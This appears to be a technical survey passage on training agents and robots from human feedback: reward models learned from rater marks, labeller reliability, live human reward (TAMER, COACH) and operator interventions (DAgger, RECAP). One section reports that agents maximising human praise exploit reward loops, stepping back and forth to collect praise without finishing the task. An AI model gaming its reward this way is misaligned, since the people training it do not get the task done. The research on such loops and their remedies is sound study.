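Raters watched each five-minute episode from the solver's point of view and could skip back and forth. They placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or got closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For example, if the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, raters would mark picking up the duck as positive and wandering into another room as negative. Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater, and the average was 1.2.

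Earlier work, such as Christiano and colleagues', had asked people to compare two clips. Abramson and colleagues thought this would work badly in the Playhouse, where two episodes could differ in room, task and conversation, so they compared moments within the same episode instead. A positive mark between two moments means the rater prefers the later one, and a negative mark means the earlier one.

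To learn from these preferences, they trained a network to give each moment a utility $U$, based on everything that had happened in the episode so far. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, turns a difference in utility into the probability that a person prefers one option to another:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(U_A - U_B\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

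Training should make the raters' actual preferences as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of their probability, which gives the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(U_{\text{preferred}} - U_{\text{other}}\big).$$

The formula in the paper's main text is easy to misread because it has no minus sign and puts the preferred moment second. The pseudocode in the appendix, which has the form shown here, skips pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them. If there are no marks between two moments, it penalises any difference in utility, to keep the utility level while nothing important happens.

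Suppose the network gives a utility of 0.5 just before the agent lifts the mug and 1.5 just after. If the rater placed a positive mark in between, the loss is $-\log\sigma(1) \approx 0.31$. If the mark was negative, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-1) \approx 1.31$, and training will push the later utility down relative to the earlier one.

The reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t.$$

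Say the utility goes from 0.5 to 1.5 when the agent lifts the mug, falls to 0.9 when it drops the mug, and rises to 2.4 when the mug is in the box. The rewards are the changes in utility, +1.0, −0.6 and +1.5, and they add up to 1.9, the final utility minus the first. If dropping the mug returns the utility to where it was before the lift, an agent can't build up a large total by repeatedly lifting and dropping it.

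Abramson and colleagues point out that these rewards can make an agent short-sighted. Raters find it easier to judge what has just happened than its later consequences, and every mark counts equally. If the box is full, the agent must take something out to fit the mug in, but raters may often have marked emptying a box as a mistake. The discount factor of 0.96 probably made this worse, since it reduced a reward 100 steps away to less than 2% of its value.

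### Practising with a recorded setter

The team used setter-replay to let the agent practise without a live setter. The computer restored the starting layout of a recorded episode and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely as the solver. The reward model then scored the agent's actions. During this practice, the agent also continued training to imitate human solvers.

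A recorded setter can't answer a clarifying question or take an object that the agent holds out. The agent can only practise tasks that somebody has already set. The room must also return to exactly the same state, which is easy in a simulator but impractical for most robots. The team also tried replacing the recording with a second agent trained to act as a setter. Solvers trained this way did equally well in live sessions but worse on deliberately difficult instructions.

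In live five-minute sessions, human setters judged that the agent trained with rewards succeeded 89% of the time. The paper gives this as both 92% and 93% of the human success rate, so human solvers succeeded roughly 96% of the time. The agent trained only by cloning did significantly worse. The difference may understate the improvement, because the same team's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) found that setters tend to give easier instructions to weaker agents.

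Further experiments suggest that the human judgements mattered. The team trained agents on programmed rewards for six simple tasks, such as putting one object next to another. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions from people. For tower building, the team repeated the cycle, collecting new episodes with the improved agent and rating them. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people.

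DeepMind then moved on to commercial video games. The first SIMA agent learned by behavioural cloning, and DeepMind used human judges to test it. SIMA 2 can also practise on its own, with a Gemini model scoring its attempts.

Robotics developers now train reward models meant to work for many robots and tasks. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on 45,072 episodes, each scored from 1 to 5 for the progress made by the end. *Robometer* (2026) also uses comparisons between attempts, and it estimates progress throughout the episode. When a robot dropped a marker on its way to a pen holder, Robometer's estimate fell sharply, while the estimate from Lee and colleagues' model stayed high. A negative mark from a Playhouse rater would also have required the estimate to fall.

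Researchers still check these models against human judgement. Lee and colleagues had a person verify every example in their test set and discarded any that failed. This gives cleaner labels but may make the test easier, since it probably removes doubtful cases.

### How often labellers are wrong

The Playhouse team measured how reliable its raters were. In the 2020 work, individual raters judging human solvers agreed with the majority verdict about 88% of the time. This figure slightly overstates agreement, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. In the later test suite, raters were close to 90% accurate on episodes with known answers, averaged over successes and failures.

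*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* also reviewed 100 episodes in which a human player had attempted a task and a rater had marked a failure. The player was responsible in 59 episodes, for example because they dropped something or ran out of time. In 11, the rater had marked a success as a failure. Another 15 were ambiguous, with disputes over whether an object was pink or how many objects were in the room. In the last 15, the rater had been very strict, as when one rejected a row of potted plants because some lay on their sides. The review covered only attempts marked as failures, so it can't show how often raters passed an attempt that should have failed.

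These errors also affect comparisons with people. Average participants scored about 73% on the test suite, while experts could get close to 100%. An agent that beats the average human score may therefore still score well below a careful person.

### What counts as success?

It is hard to call a strict label an error when nobody has defined success. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that had to place a mug under a coffee dispenser. The simulator's check passed the attempt because the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper had moved away, but human judges failed it because the mug was lying on its side. Across 6,500 attempts at 65 kinds of action, the simulator's checks agreed with people only 69% of the time.

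A frontier model acting as a judge reached 86% agreement. Its mistakes included adding requirements of its own, such as closing a cabinet door that had been open from the start. Lyu and colleagues used a smaller model and raised agreement to 97% by having it write down the conditions for success before it saw the result. The same precaution should help human labellers, who might otherwise adjust their standard to fit the attempt they are judging.

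Written rules can still differ between projects. Abi Raad and colleagues told their judges to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. An arm that nudged a spoon before putting the mug in the box would fail under this rule, but it would pass under a rule based on the mug's final position. A reward model trained on both sets of labels would learn from contradictory examples.

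### What the camera leaves out

People can't apply even a clear rule if the recording doesn't show the relevant object. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents an automatic judge of robot success, warns that nobody can confirm success or failure if the target is out of view, as often happens with wrist cameras, or if the video ends too early. Viewing only some of the frames can also mean missing a spill or a brief contact. *FailBench* (2026) describes a case in which grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera but were still on the table in two other views. The model judge labelled the attempt a success despite having all three views. A person who saw only the first view would have had little reason to disagree with that label.

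Safety can also be hard to label from video. *SafeStage* (2026) compared its automatic safety checks with human judgements of 240 simulated episodes. It treated the human labels as a visual check, not as ground truth, because a light touch or a gap that is slightly too small can be hard to see.

Sometimes the labeller sees more than the recording shows. In *Rollout then Recycle*, a single operator labelled each attempt and also stopped the failed ones. At one workstation the front camera was misaligned, and on the two-armed setup one wrist camera was slightly blurry. The operator may well have judged those attempts correctly, but a reward model has to predict the judgement from the flawed images.

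### Success, quality and preference

Agreement also depends on what labellers have to judge. A success label is quick to give but leaves out most of what people notice about an attempt. *Eval-Actions* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.53 between success labels and experts' quality grades, compared with 0.91 between the experts. People can agree well on quality if the criteria are clear. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers used written descriptions for each task to sort 908 successful attempts into high, medium and low quality. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.85.

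A single rater is less reliable for finer scores. *BOT-Scale* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected scores from eight raters for each of 800 videos. The average of the eight scores had a reliability of 0.95, where 1 means no disagreement. By the standard formula for averaging raters, that corresponds to a reliability of about 0.71 for one rater.

Preferences are easy to collect, but close comparisons are hard to judge. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators watched the same 200 pairs of videos in each of two settings and chose the better performance. All three agreed on 78.5% of pairs in the first setting and 80% in the second. A third of the pairs matched a success with a failure, which should usually be an easy choice. If all three agreed on every one of those pairs in the first setting, they all agreed on only 68% of the rest.

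People's preferences can also be consistent but differ from the reward the developers intended. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot behaviour with each clip's true score displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower score because the other looked clumsy. Whether these choices were mistakes depends on whether the robot's owner cares about clumsiness.

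People can also disagree about descriptive labels. In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026), reviewers checked machine-written descriptions of a two-armed robot's actions. They accepted 92% of the divisions between actions, but only 76% of the descriptions for the left arm and 81% for the right. Reviewers with annotation experience accepted fewer, so the measured quality of the labels depends partly on who checks them.

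### When more raters help

Adding raters is the usual way to reduce labelling errors, and it works for careless mistakes. If five people each judge an attempt correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Abi Raad and colleagues typically used five judges per video, all with at least 16 hours' experience of the game.

When collecting labels to train a reward model, it is often more useful to have a rater label a new episode than to have a second rater label the same one, because random errors partly cancel out across many episodes. The Playhouse team's choice of 1.2 raters per episode is therefore reasonable. Neither more raters nor more episodes will help if the errors have a common cause. For example, if the camera can't show whether a mug is in a box or behind it, every rater has to guess from the same picture.

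## People as a live source of reward

A person who provides live reward judges the robot while it is learning, and each judgement changes what the robot does next. A labeller can give the same ratings, but she works from a finished recording, which she can pause and rewind and which her ratings don't affect. By the time the person giving live reward reacts, the robot has already moved on, and she misses some moments because she is looking elsewhere. The robot's earlier behaviour also changes which actions she thinks deserve a rating.

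Standard reinforcement learning assumes that rewards follow a fixed rule. The methods in this section drop that assumption and differ mainly in what they assume a person's reward means.

### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

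Participants couldn't give orders or move anything. They dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1, and could click on an object to show that the message was about that object. The researchers recorded these clicks to learn what people meant, but Sophie's algorithm didn't use them. The algorithm was Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action, with a discount factor of 0.75. All but one participant taught Sophie the task. Participants earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards.

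The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf, presumably to tell Sophie to pick it up. Q-learning cannot use such a hint and credits the reward to Sophie's last action, such as turning to face the shelf.

People also preferred praise. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most participants gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing badly. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Another possible reason, Thomaz and colleagues suggest, is that Sophie did not visibly react to a negative message, so people may have concluded that the robot was ignoring it.

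Feedback rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to tail off as people got used to the task. It averaged 0.77 rewards per action. Participants said they had come to see that their feedback was working, though with a delay. Many stopped clicking on objects after noticing, correctly, that it made no difference. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of these figures come from only 13 people, but the main problem for the algorithm is clear enough. It received a single number, which people were using to judge, steer and encourage.

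### TAMER: predict the feedback, then act on it

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, chose not to add up people's rewards at all. Their method, TAMER, learns to predict the feedback $\hat H(o,a)$ that the person would give to action $a$ at observation $o$. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \hat H(o_t, a).$$

The formula contains no future rewards, so TAMER behaves like reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reason that the person has already looked ahead. Someone praises the arm for lifting the mug because lifting it helps get it to the box, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute that again.

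A key press arrives late, so TAMER has to estimate which action it was about. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of a reaction delay of $x$ seconds. The share of the credit that goes to a recent step $i$, which ran from $t_i$ to $t_{i-1}$ seconds before the key press, is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

If the feedback is $h$, the algorithm adjusts $\hat H$ to reduce the squared error

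$$\Big(h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat H(o_i,a_i)\Big)^2.$$

If the mug arm acts ten times a second and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, each of the four actions in that window gets a quarter of the credit.

TAMER's predictor is similar to the reward model that let the mug arm practise overnight, except that a person is still present to correct the predictor's mistakes.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by giving them reward. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, when most of the published learning algorithms that Knox and Stone compared had barely started to improve. But the best of those algorithms went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, while most of the human trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent's play any further. In a second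 test, 19 people taught a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. TAMER again took an early lead over a well-tuned learning algorithm, but the algorithm caught up after about five episodes.

### Earning praise by going nowhere

When reward comes from human praise, an agent that looks ahead can do worse than one that ignores the future, although designers of ordinary reinforcement learning rarely set the discount factor below 0.9. Suppose the gripper is holding the mug five steps from the box. The person presses +1 for every step towards the box, presses nothing when the gripper retreats, and gives +10 when the mug goes in. Going straight to the box earns 5 + 10 = 15. Stepping forward and back earns 1 every two steps, or 50 in an episode of 100 steps, without ever putting the mug in the box.

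Discounting shrinks the profit from this loop. With discount factor $\gamma$, looping for ever is worth

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2},$$

and finishing the task is worth $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4+10\gamma^5$.

| Discount factor | Finish the task | Loop for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 14.4 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 15 | no limit |

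At a discount factor of 0, the agent compares only the +1 for a step forward with the 0 for a step back, so it always goes forward. The person could also remove the gain from stepping back and forth by pressing −1 for each step back, much like the Playhouse model's rewards for changes in utility.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested whether feedback from real trainers allows such loops. They built a reward model from the feedback of each of the 19 people who had trained the simulated car, then had new agents maximise the predicted reward under 15 discount factors. Agents got the worst possible score under all 19 models at a discount factor of 1, and under 18 of them at 0.99. These agents collected more predicted reward than the agents that reached the top of the hill.

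Those 19 people had been training short-sighted agents and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone ran a live version, in which online workers taught a robot to navigate a 30-square grid. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one loop with positive total reward.

The remedy was to continue the task after the robot reached the goal. The program put the robot back at the start and counted the rewards that followed towards the actions it had taken before the reset. Reaching the goal no longer ended the praise, and agents with a discount factor of 0.99 learned the task. Knox and Stone also found evidence that these agents had learned where the goal was as well as which steps the trainer approved of. That would help if someone blocked the usual route, whereas a TAMER trainer would have to approve the new route step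 by step.

This worked, but the program had the map and recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per action. When it concentrated its updates on squares near the robot, as many practical algorithms do, performance dropped, apparently again because of the trainers' positive bias. A real kitchen has far too many states to recalculate the value of every one this way.

### Is praise a signal or a payment?

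The loops could mean that people are bad at designing incentives, or that they aren't trying to design any. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, argue for the second explanation. A parent who gives a toddler sweets for using the toilet hopes the child will conclude that using the toilet is right, and would be dismayed if the child concluded that it was a good way to get sweets. A learner that takes feedback as a signal works out which target behaviour $\pi^*$ the teacher probably has in mind:

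$$P(\pi^* \mid f_0,\dots,f_t) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid o_i, a_i, \pi^*).$$

Here $f_i$ is the feedback on step $i$, and the last factor is the probability that the teacher would give that feedback if $\pi^*$ were the target. This learner gains nothing by walking back and forth to collect praise, because it treats praise only as evidence about the target.

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 39 people judged single steps by virtual dogs that were supposed to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. The scale ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of the people gave feedback that created at least one loop a treat-seeking dog could exploit. For loops that included punishments, the researchers used each person's own view of what dogs like to check whether the loop was exploitable. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two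 scoldings and two rounds of praise than nothing.

Only 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the signalling theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, which neither theory predicted. A reward loop that appears when people judge steps in isolation may be an oversight that a teacher would fix after seeing a dog exploit it.

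In a later experiment, each of 180 participants trained a dog that actually learned from their feedback. Some dogs ran algorithms that maximised reward, and others ran algorithms that inferred the target behaviour. Nearly all kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the inferring dogs consistently went into the house. The reward-maximising dogs walked about on the path collecting praise, and their trainers reduced praise for intermediate steps no more than the other trainers did. Every algorithm could learn the task, since simulated teachers that rewarded only reaching the house and punished mistakes succeeded with all of them.

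This is strong evidence that adding up people's praise is the wrong way to use it, but weaker evidence about what the trainers intended, because a person can watch a dog pace up and down without realising that their own praise is the cause. People do seem to read punishment as a signal when they think about its effects on others. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect harmless punishments that convey a message to work as well as harmful ones.

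Knox and Stone, however, found that most of their trainers gave more punishment than praise when the agent had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1. This may not mean that the trainers adapted to the discount factor, because the count included all the feedback in a session, and an agent that goes in circles gives its trainer more to punish. Ho and colleagues compared feedback on the same correct steps, which is a better test of whether the teaching strategy changed.

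### COACH: feedback as a comment on the current policy

In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, trainers praised correct steps less as a dog improved, though their feedback was still positive after a simulated week without mistakes. A robot that always expects the same praise for the same action would interpret this decline as a sign that it was doing worse.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people praised an action when it improved on earlier behaviour and criticised the same action when it didn't. Participants watched a virtual dog walk to a goal twice and then take a mediocre route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the first step of that route +9.8 on average if their dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden squares, −18.3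 if it had taken the mediocre route all along, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that behaves like this, called the advantage:

$$A^\pi(o,a) = Q^\pi(o,a) - V^\pi(o).$$

$Q^\pi(o,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(o)$ is the expected total from following $\pi$ from the start. Suppose the person values dropping the mug into the box from a height at 2, lowering it but letting go too early at 5, and setting it down gently at 9. While the arm nearly always drops the mug, letting go too early has an advantage ($Q^\pi - V^\pi$) of about 5 − 2 = +3, and she praises it. Once the arm nearly always sets the mug down gently, the same early release has an advantage of about 5 − 9 = −4, and she complains.

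MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH, on the assumption that a person's feedback $f$ is an estimate of the advantage. COACH puts it directly into the policy update:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the direction to change the parameters to make action $a$ more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves the parameters unchanged. Once the arm always sets the mug down gently, the advantage of doing so is zero, so the person can stop pressing keys without undoing the training.

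Calling the person in COACH a "reward source" stretches the term, because the algorithm doesn't try to maximize praise, and a perfectly trained COACH robot would receive none. The person still fits that role better than the role of labeller, because the algorithm uses her reactions to update the policy as it runs.

The team tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the authors, used a games controller to teach it five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow a pink ball, which the trainer then used to lead it to a cylinder. A large reward on arrival taught it to go to the cylinder without the ball. The study had a single expert trainer and relied on hand-built image features, so it is more a demonstration than a test of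 what ordinary users could do.

TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours on the same robot but failed on the two that combined skills, and the team found out why. They trained TAMER with a burst of rewards to stop when it saw the ball, and then to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both objects, the robot correctly stopped, but after the trainer gave it one reward, it drove forward. One reward was less than the earlier burst, so TAMER had lowered its predicted reward for stopping below its predicted reward for driving forward. Under COACH, any positive reward for stopping would have made stopping more likely.

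*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if every piece of feedback exactly equals the advantage. Real trainers can't see the policy and have to guess it from the robot's behaviour, so the proof supports the design but doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will converge with them.

### Is live reward obsolete?

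Developers have good reasons to avoid live human reward, starting with the hours of human time it takes, which deterred Christiano and colleagues. If a trainer rewarded the mug arm at the rate Sophie's teachers used, 0.77 rewards per action, ten actions a second would require almost eight key presses a second, or about 28,000 an hour. By comparison, Playhouse raters placed about 14 marks on a five-minute recording. Spreading credit over several actions reduces the number of presses, but someone still has to watch all of the practice.

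The judgements are also hard to reuse. If COACH's assumption is right, a key press means that the robot did better than it usually does, so the judgement goes out of date as soon as the policy changes. A tick for "mug in box" remains true and can train any number of later policies.

Delayed feedback causes more trouble as robots get faster. MacGlashan and colleagues cite typical reaction delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The mug arm takes two to eight actions in that time, so a complaint about tilting the mug may be applied to the movement that straightens it. No single correction for delay suits every task. COACH on the TurtleBot assumed a delay of 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep neural networks, found that just over one second worked for its own task and trainers. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues,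 2018) reports that feedback can harm learning if the algorithm treats late reactions as immediate.

Fatigue is plausible, but the evidence for it is surprisingly thin. Several studies report that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on, which could be tiredness or, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, a natural response to a learner that needs less correction. Sophie's teachers gave more feedback over time, and the Tetris trainers stopped because they saw no further improvement to make. Arakawa and colleagues simply assume that the person will leave before the agent has finished learning. Their agent picks the action with the largest value of

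$$\alpha_q\,\hat Q(o,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat H(o,a),$$

where $\hat Q$ predicts the task's own long-term reward, $\hat H$ predicts the person's feedback, and the weight $\alpha_h$ shrinks towards zero. The person's advice guides early exploration and then fades out. This outperformed either source alone in two small grid games, but programs played the part of the human trainers, so the result can't show how soon a real person would tire.

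Research on live feedback continues. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of methods for teaching robots delicate hand movements, still includes judgements like those used in TAMER and COACH. Some researchers are trying to eliminate the key presses. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) turns brain signals into rewards for a simulated arm that moves objects around obstacles. The resulting policies did much better than those trained on a sparse task reward and about as well as those trained on a detailed one. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) adds the decoded signals to the task's own reward, so the person no longer has to supply the whole reward.

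The objection to live reward is therefore largely right for long training runs. It's much weaker for a short session in which somebody wants to adjust a robot's behaviour to their own taste, or can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) recommends live feedback for tasks that are hard or impossible to demonstrate. It is reasonable to ask a person to spend two minutes training a TurtleBot. Luo and colleagues, however, needed six hours to train an arm to fit a timing belt. At ten actions a second, a person judging the arm at the same rate as Sophie's teachers would have to press a key more than 160,000 times in those six hours.

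## People who take over from the robot

Suppose the mug arm is working on its own while an operator watches with her hand on the controls. The gripper catches the mug's rim and the mug begins to tip. She takes over, straightens the mug and hands control back to the policy. The timing of this intervention shows that something was going wrong, much like a negative mark from a labeller. Her movements show what to do instead, like a demonstration, except that they start from a situation the policy caused.

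Algorithms learn from a person's takeover in three main ways. Some copy her movements, using her as a source of behaviour. Others penalise the robot's steps before she took over, which trains the policy to avoid takeovers and uses her as a source of reward. A third group stores her movements with the robot's own experience and estimates their value from the task reward. Copying works best if people's corrections are good, and penalising works best if people step in at the right moments. Recent experiments cast some doubt on both assumptions.

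### Copying the correction

Ross and colleagues, who proved the bounds on compounding error, also proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The policy runs, an expert labels each observation it encountered with the right action, and the policy trains again on the old and new data. This is awkward with a robot arm, because the expert has to name an action many times a second without seeing the action's effect. In the human-gated version, HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes control only when she thinks it necessary. In other variants, a program decides when to call her. SafeDAgger uses a learned safety classifier, and ThriftyDAgger estimates how unfamiliar and how risky the situation is.

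Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, applied HG-DAgger to eight tasks, from hanging a mug on a rack to preparing breakfast with a two-armed robot on wheels. Their operators hold motorised leader arms that move along with the robot while the policy is in charge. Touching a grip transfers control, and by then the operator's hands are already in the right position. After each round of 25 episodes, the team retrained the policy from the same starting weights on the dataset

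$$\mathcal{D}_r = \mathcal{D}_{r-1} \cup \{(o_t,a_t) : \text{the person was in control at step } t \text{ of round } r\}.$$

The original policies succeeded in 25.6% of attempts on average. Adding 100 ordinary demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, while adding the corrections from 100 supervised episodes raised it to 93.9%. For opening a fridge and picking up a radio in simulation, extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, but corrections raised it to 90%. Corrections focus the operator's effort on situations where the policy fails, but they don't close the imitation gap that arises if she can see more than the cameras.

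The formula leaves out everything the robot did by itself. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) introduced Sirius, which keeps those steps but gives more weight to corrections and less to the steps just before a takeover, because the person evidently saw a failure coming. Ai and colleagues compared four ways of using the data on their two simulated tasks. The table gives success rates after four rounds.

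| What the policy learns from | Fridge and radio | Picking strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| All steps, including the robot's own | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| All steps, weighted as in Sirius | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| Frozen policy plus a network that adjusts its actions | 19.6% | 46.8% |

Copying everything did little harm on the fridge task but great harm on the strawberry task, probably because the strawberry policy also learned its own mistakes. The comparison favoured copying in one respect, because a person decided when to take over but a motion-planning program carried out the correction, so the policy never had to learn from a hurried or clumsy operator. On the six real-robot tasks, people made the corrections themselves and the final policies succeeded at least 92% of the time, but the team did not compare the other algorithms on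 those tasks.

### Penalising what came before

According to *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), RLIF gives the policy a negative reward when a person takes over and zero otherwise. The policy learns to avoid takeovers, without any other definition of the task. This should tolerate clumsy corrections, since the reward depends only on when the person stepped in. But it relies more on the person's attention. If she looks away while the arm drops a mug, the attempt gets the same reward as a perfect one.

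Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, combined the penalty with copying. Their method keeps a cloned policy fixed and trains a second network to add an adjustment to each of its actions. When a person takes over, the network learns to output the difference between her action and the one the cloned policy would have taken. The algorithm also lowers the reward for the last three steps before the takeover:

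$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - 0.05 \times 0.6^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2,$$

where $t$ is the last step before the person took control. The penalties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, which is tiny next to the reward of 10 for success. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so that frequent help can't outweigh the task reward.

The robot acts seven times a second, so the three penalised steps cover less than half a second. People can take longer than that to react, so the original mistake may have happened before the penalised steps. Reinforcement learning can still discourage the mistake, because the algorithm passes the low value of a bad situation back to the actions that led to it.

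Iavorskaia and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn on an easy task, putting a peg in a hole. The full method reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the penalty, the policy was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Without copying, it reached only 20%. The robot therefore learned more from people's actions than from their timing, though one easy insertion task is weak evidence about others.

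### Letting the reward decide

Luo and colleagues' HIL-SERL system trains real robot arms. It adds the person's actions to the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the algorithm repeatedly draws examples. A critic, a network that estimates the total future reward of an action, learns from both the person's steps and the robot's. If a correction was clumsy, the policy can eventually learn an action with a higher estimate.

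This freedom has mixed effects. In Iavorskaia and colleagues' comparison, HIL-SERL inserted a lid in 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 seconds for their own method, which stays closer to human demonstrations. But in 16% of attempts, HIL-SERL pushed the lid straight through the opening instead of inserting one edge first, which could damage the parts. It also never succeeded at threading a cable around a post and into a socket within the 45 minutes allowed, while their method reached 88% success with two cameras and 100% with three. Part of that gap arises because their method adjusted a cloned policy that already succeeded about half the time or more, whereas HIL-SERL had to learn the whole policy.

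### RECAP: every correction counts as good

Physical Intelligence's RECAP method uses people to demonstrate, correct and label. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a vision-language-action model, a large model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempts the task repeatedly. An expert operator watches some attempts and can take over, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

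The algorithm turns that single mark into a reward for every step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a large number. If the mug lands in the box 200 steps from now, the rewards from now on add up to −200. If the attempt fails, they add up to something much lower. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict this sum from the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that is going well, it is in effect estimating how many steps are left.

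The algorithm then checks whether each stretch of behaviour did better than the value function predicted. It looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second on these robots, and computes the advantage

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function estimates that 200 steps remain. If it estimates 120 one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = +30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. If the gripper fumbles with the handle and the estimate falls only to 190, the advantage is −50 − 190 + 200 = −40.

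Finally, the algorithm reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no indicator, usually with a threshold that counts about 40% of the steps in the robot's attempts as good. Each training example then carries the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" next to the instruction, and the policy trains on all the examples by supervised learning. The bad examples teach the policy which behaviour goes with the negative label. When the robot is working, it always receives the positive label, so it favours actions like those that did better than predicted.

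Human corrections are exempt from this calculation. Every action an operator takes during an intervention gets the positive label, even if its advantage would have been −40. Amin and colleagues found this rule useful and call it reasonable if one assumes that experts always make good corrections.

RECAP makes no special use of the timing of a takeover, so the steps before it get whatever label the value function gives them. If an operator rescues a failing attempt and a person then marks it as a success, the value function may learn that a tipping mug usually ends up in the box, even though it did so in the recordings only because the operator caught it. The time lost in the rescue does lower the value estimate somewhat.

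### What RECAP achieved

Practice with RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Box assembly needed more data. In each of two rounds, the team collected 600 attempts without help and 360 in which operators could take over. The number of successful tasks per hour fell after the first round, but after the second it was twice the original level.

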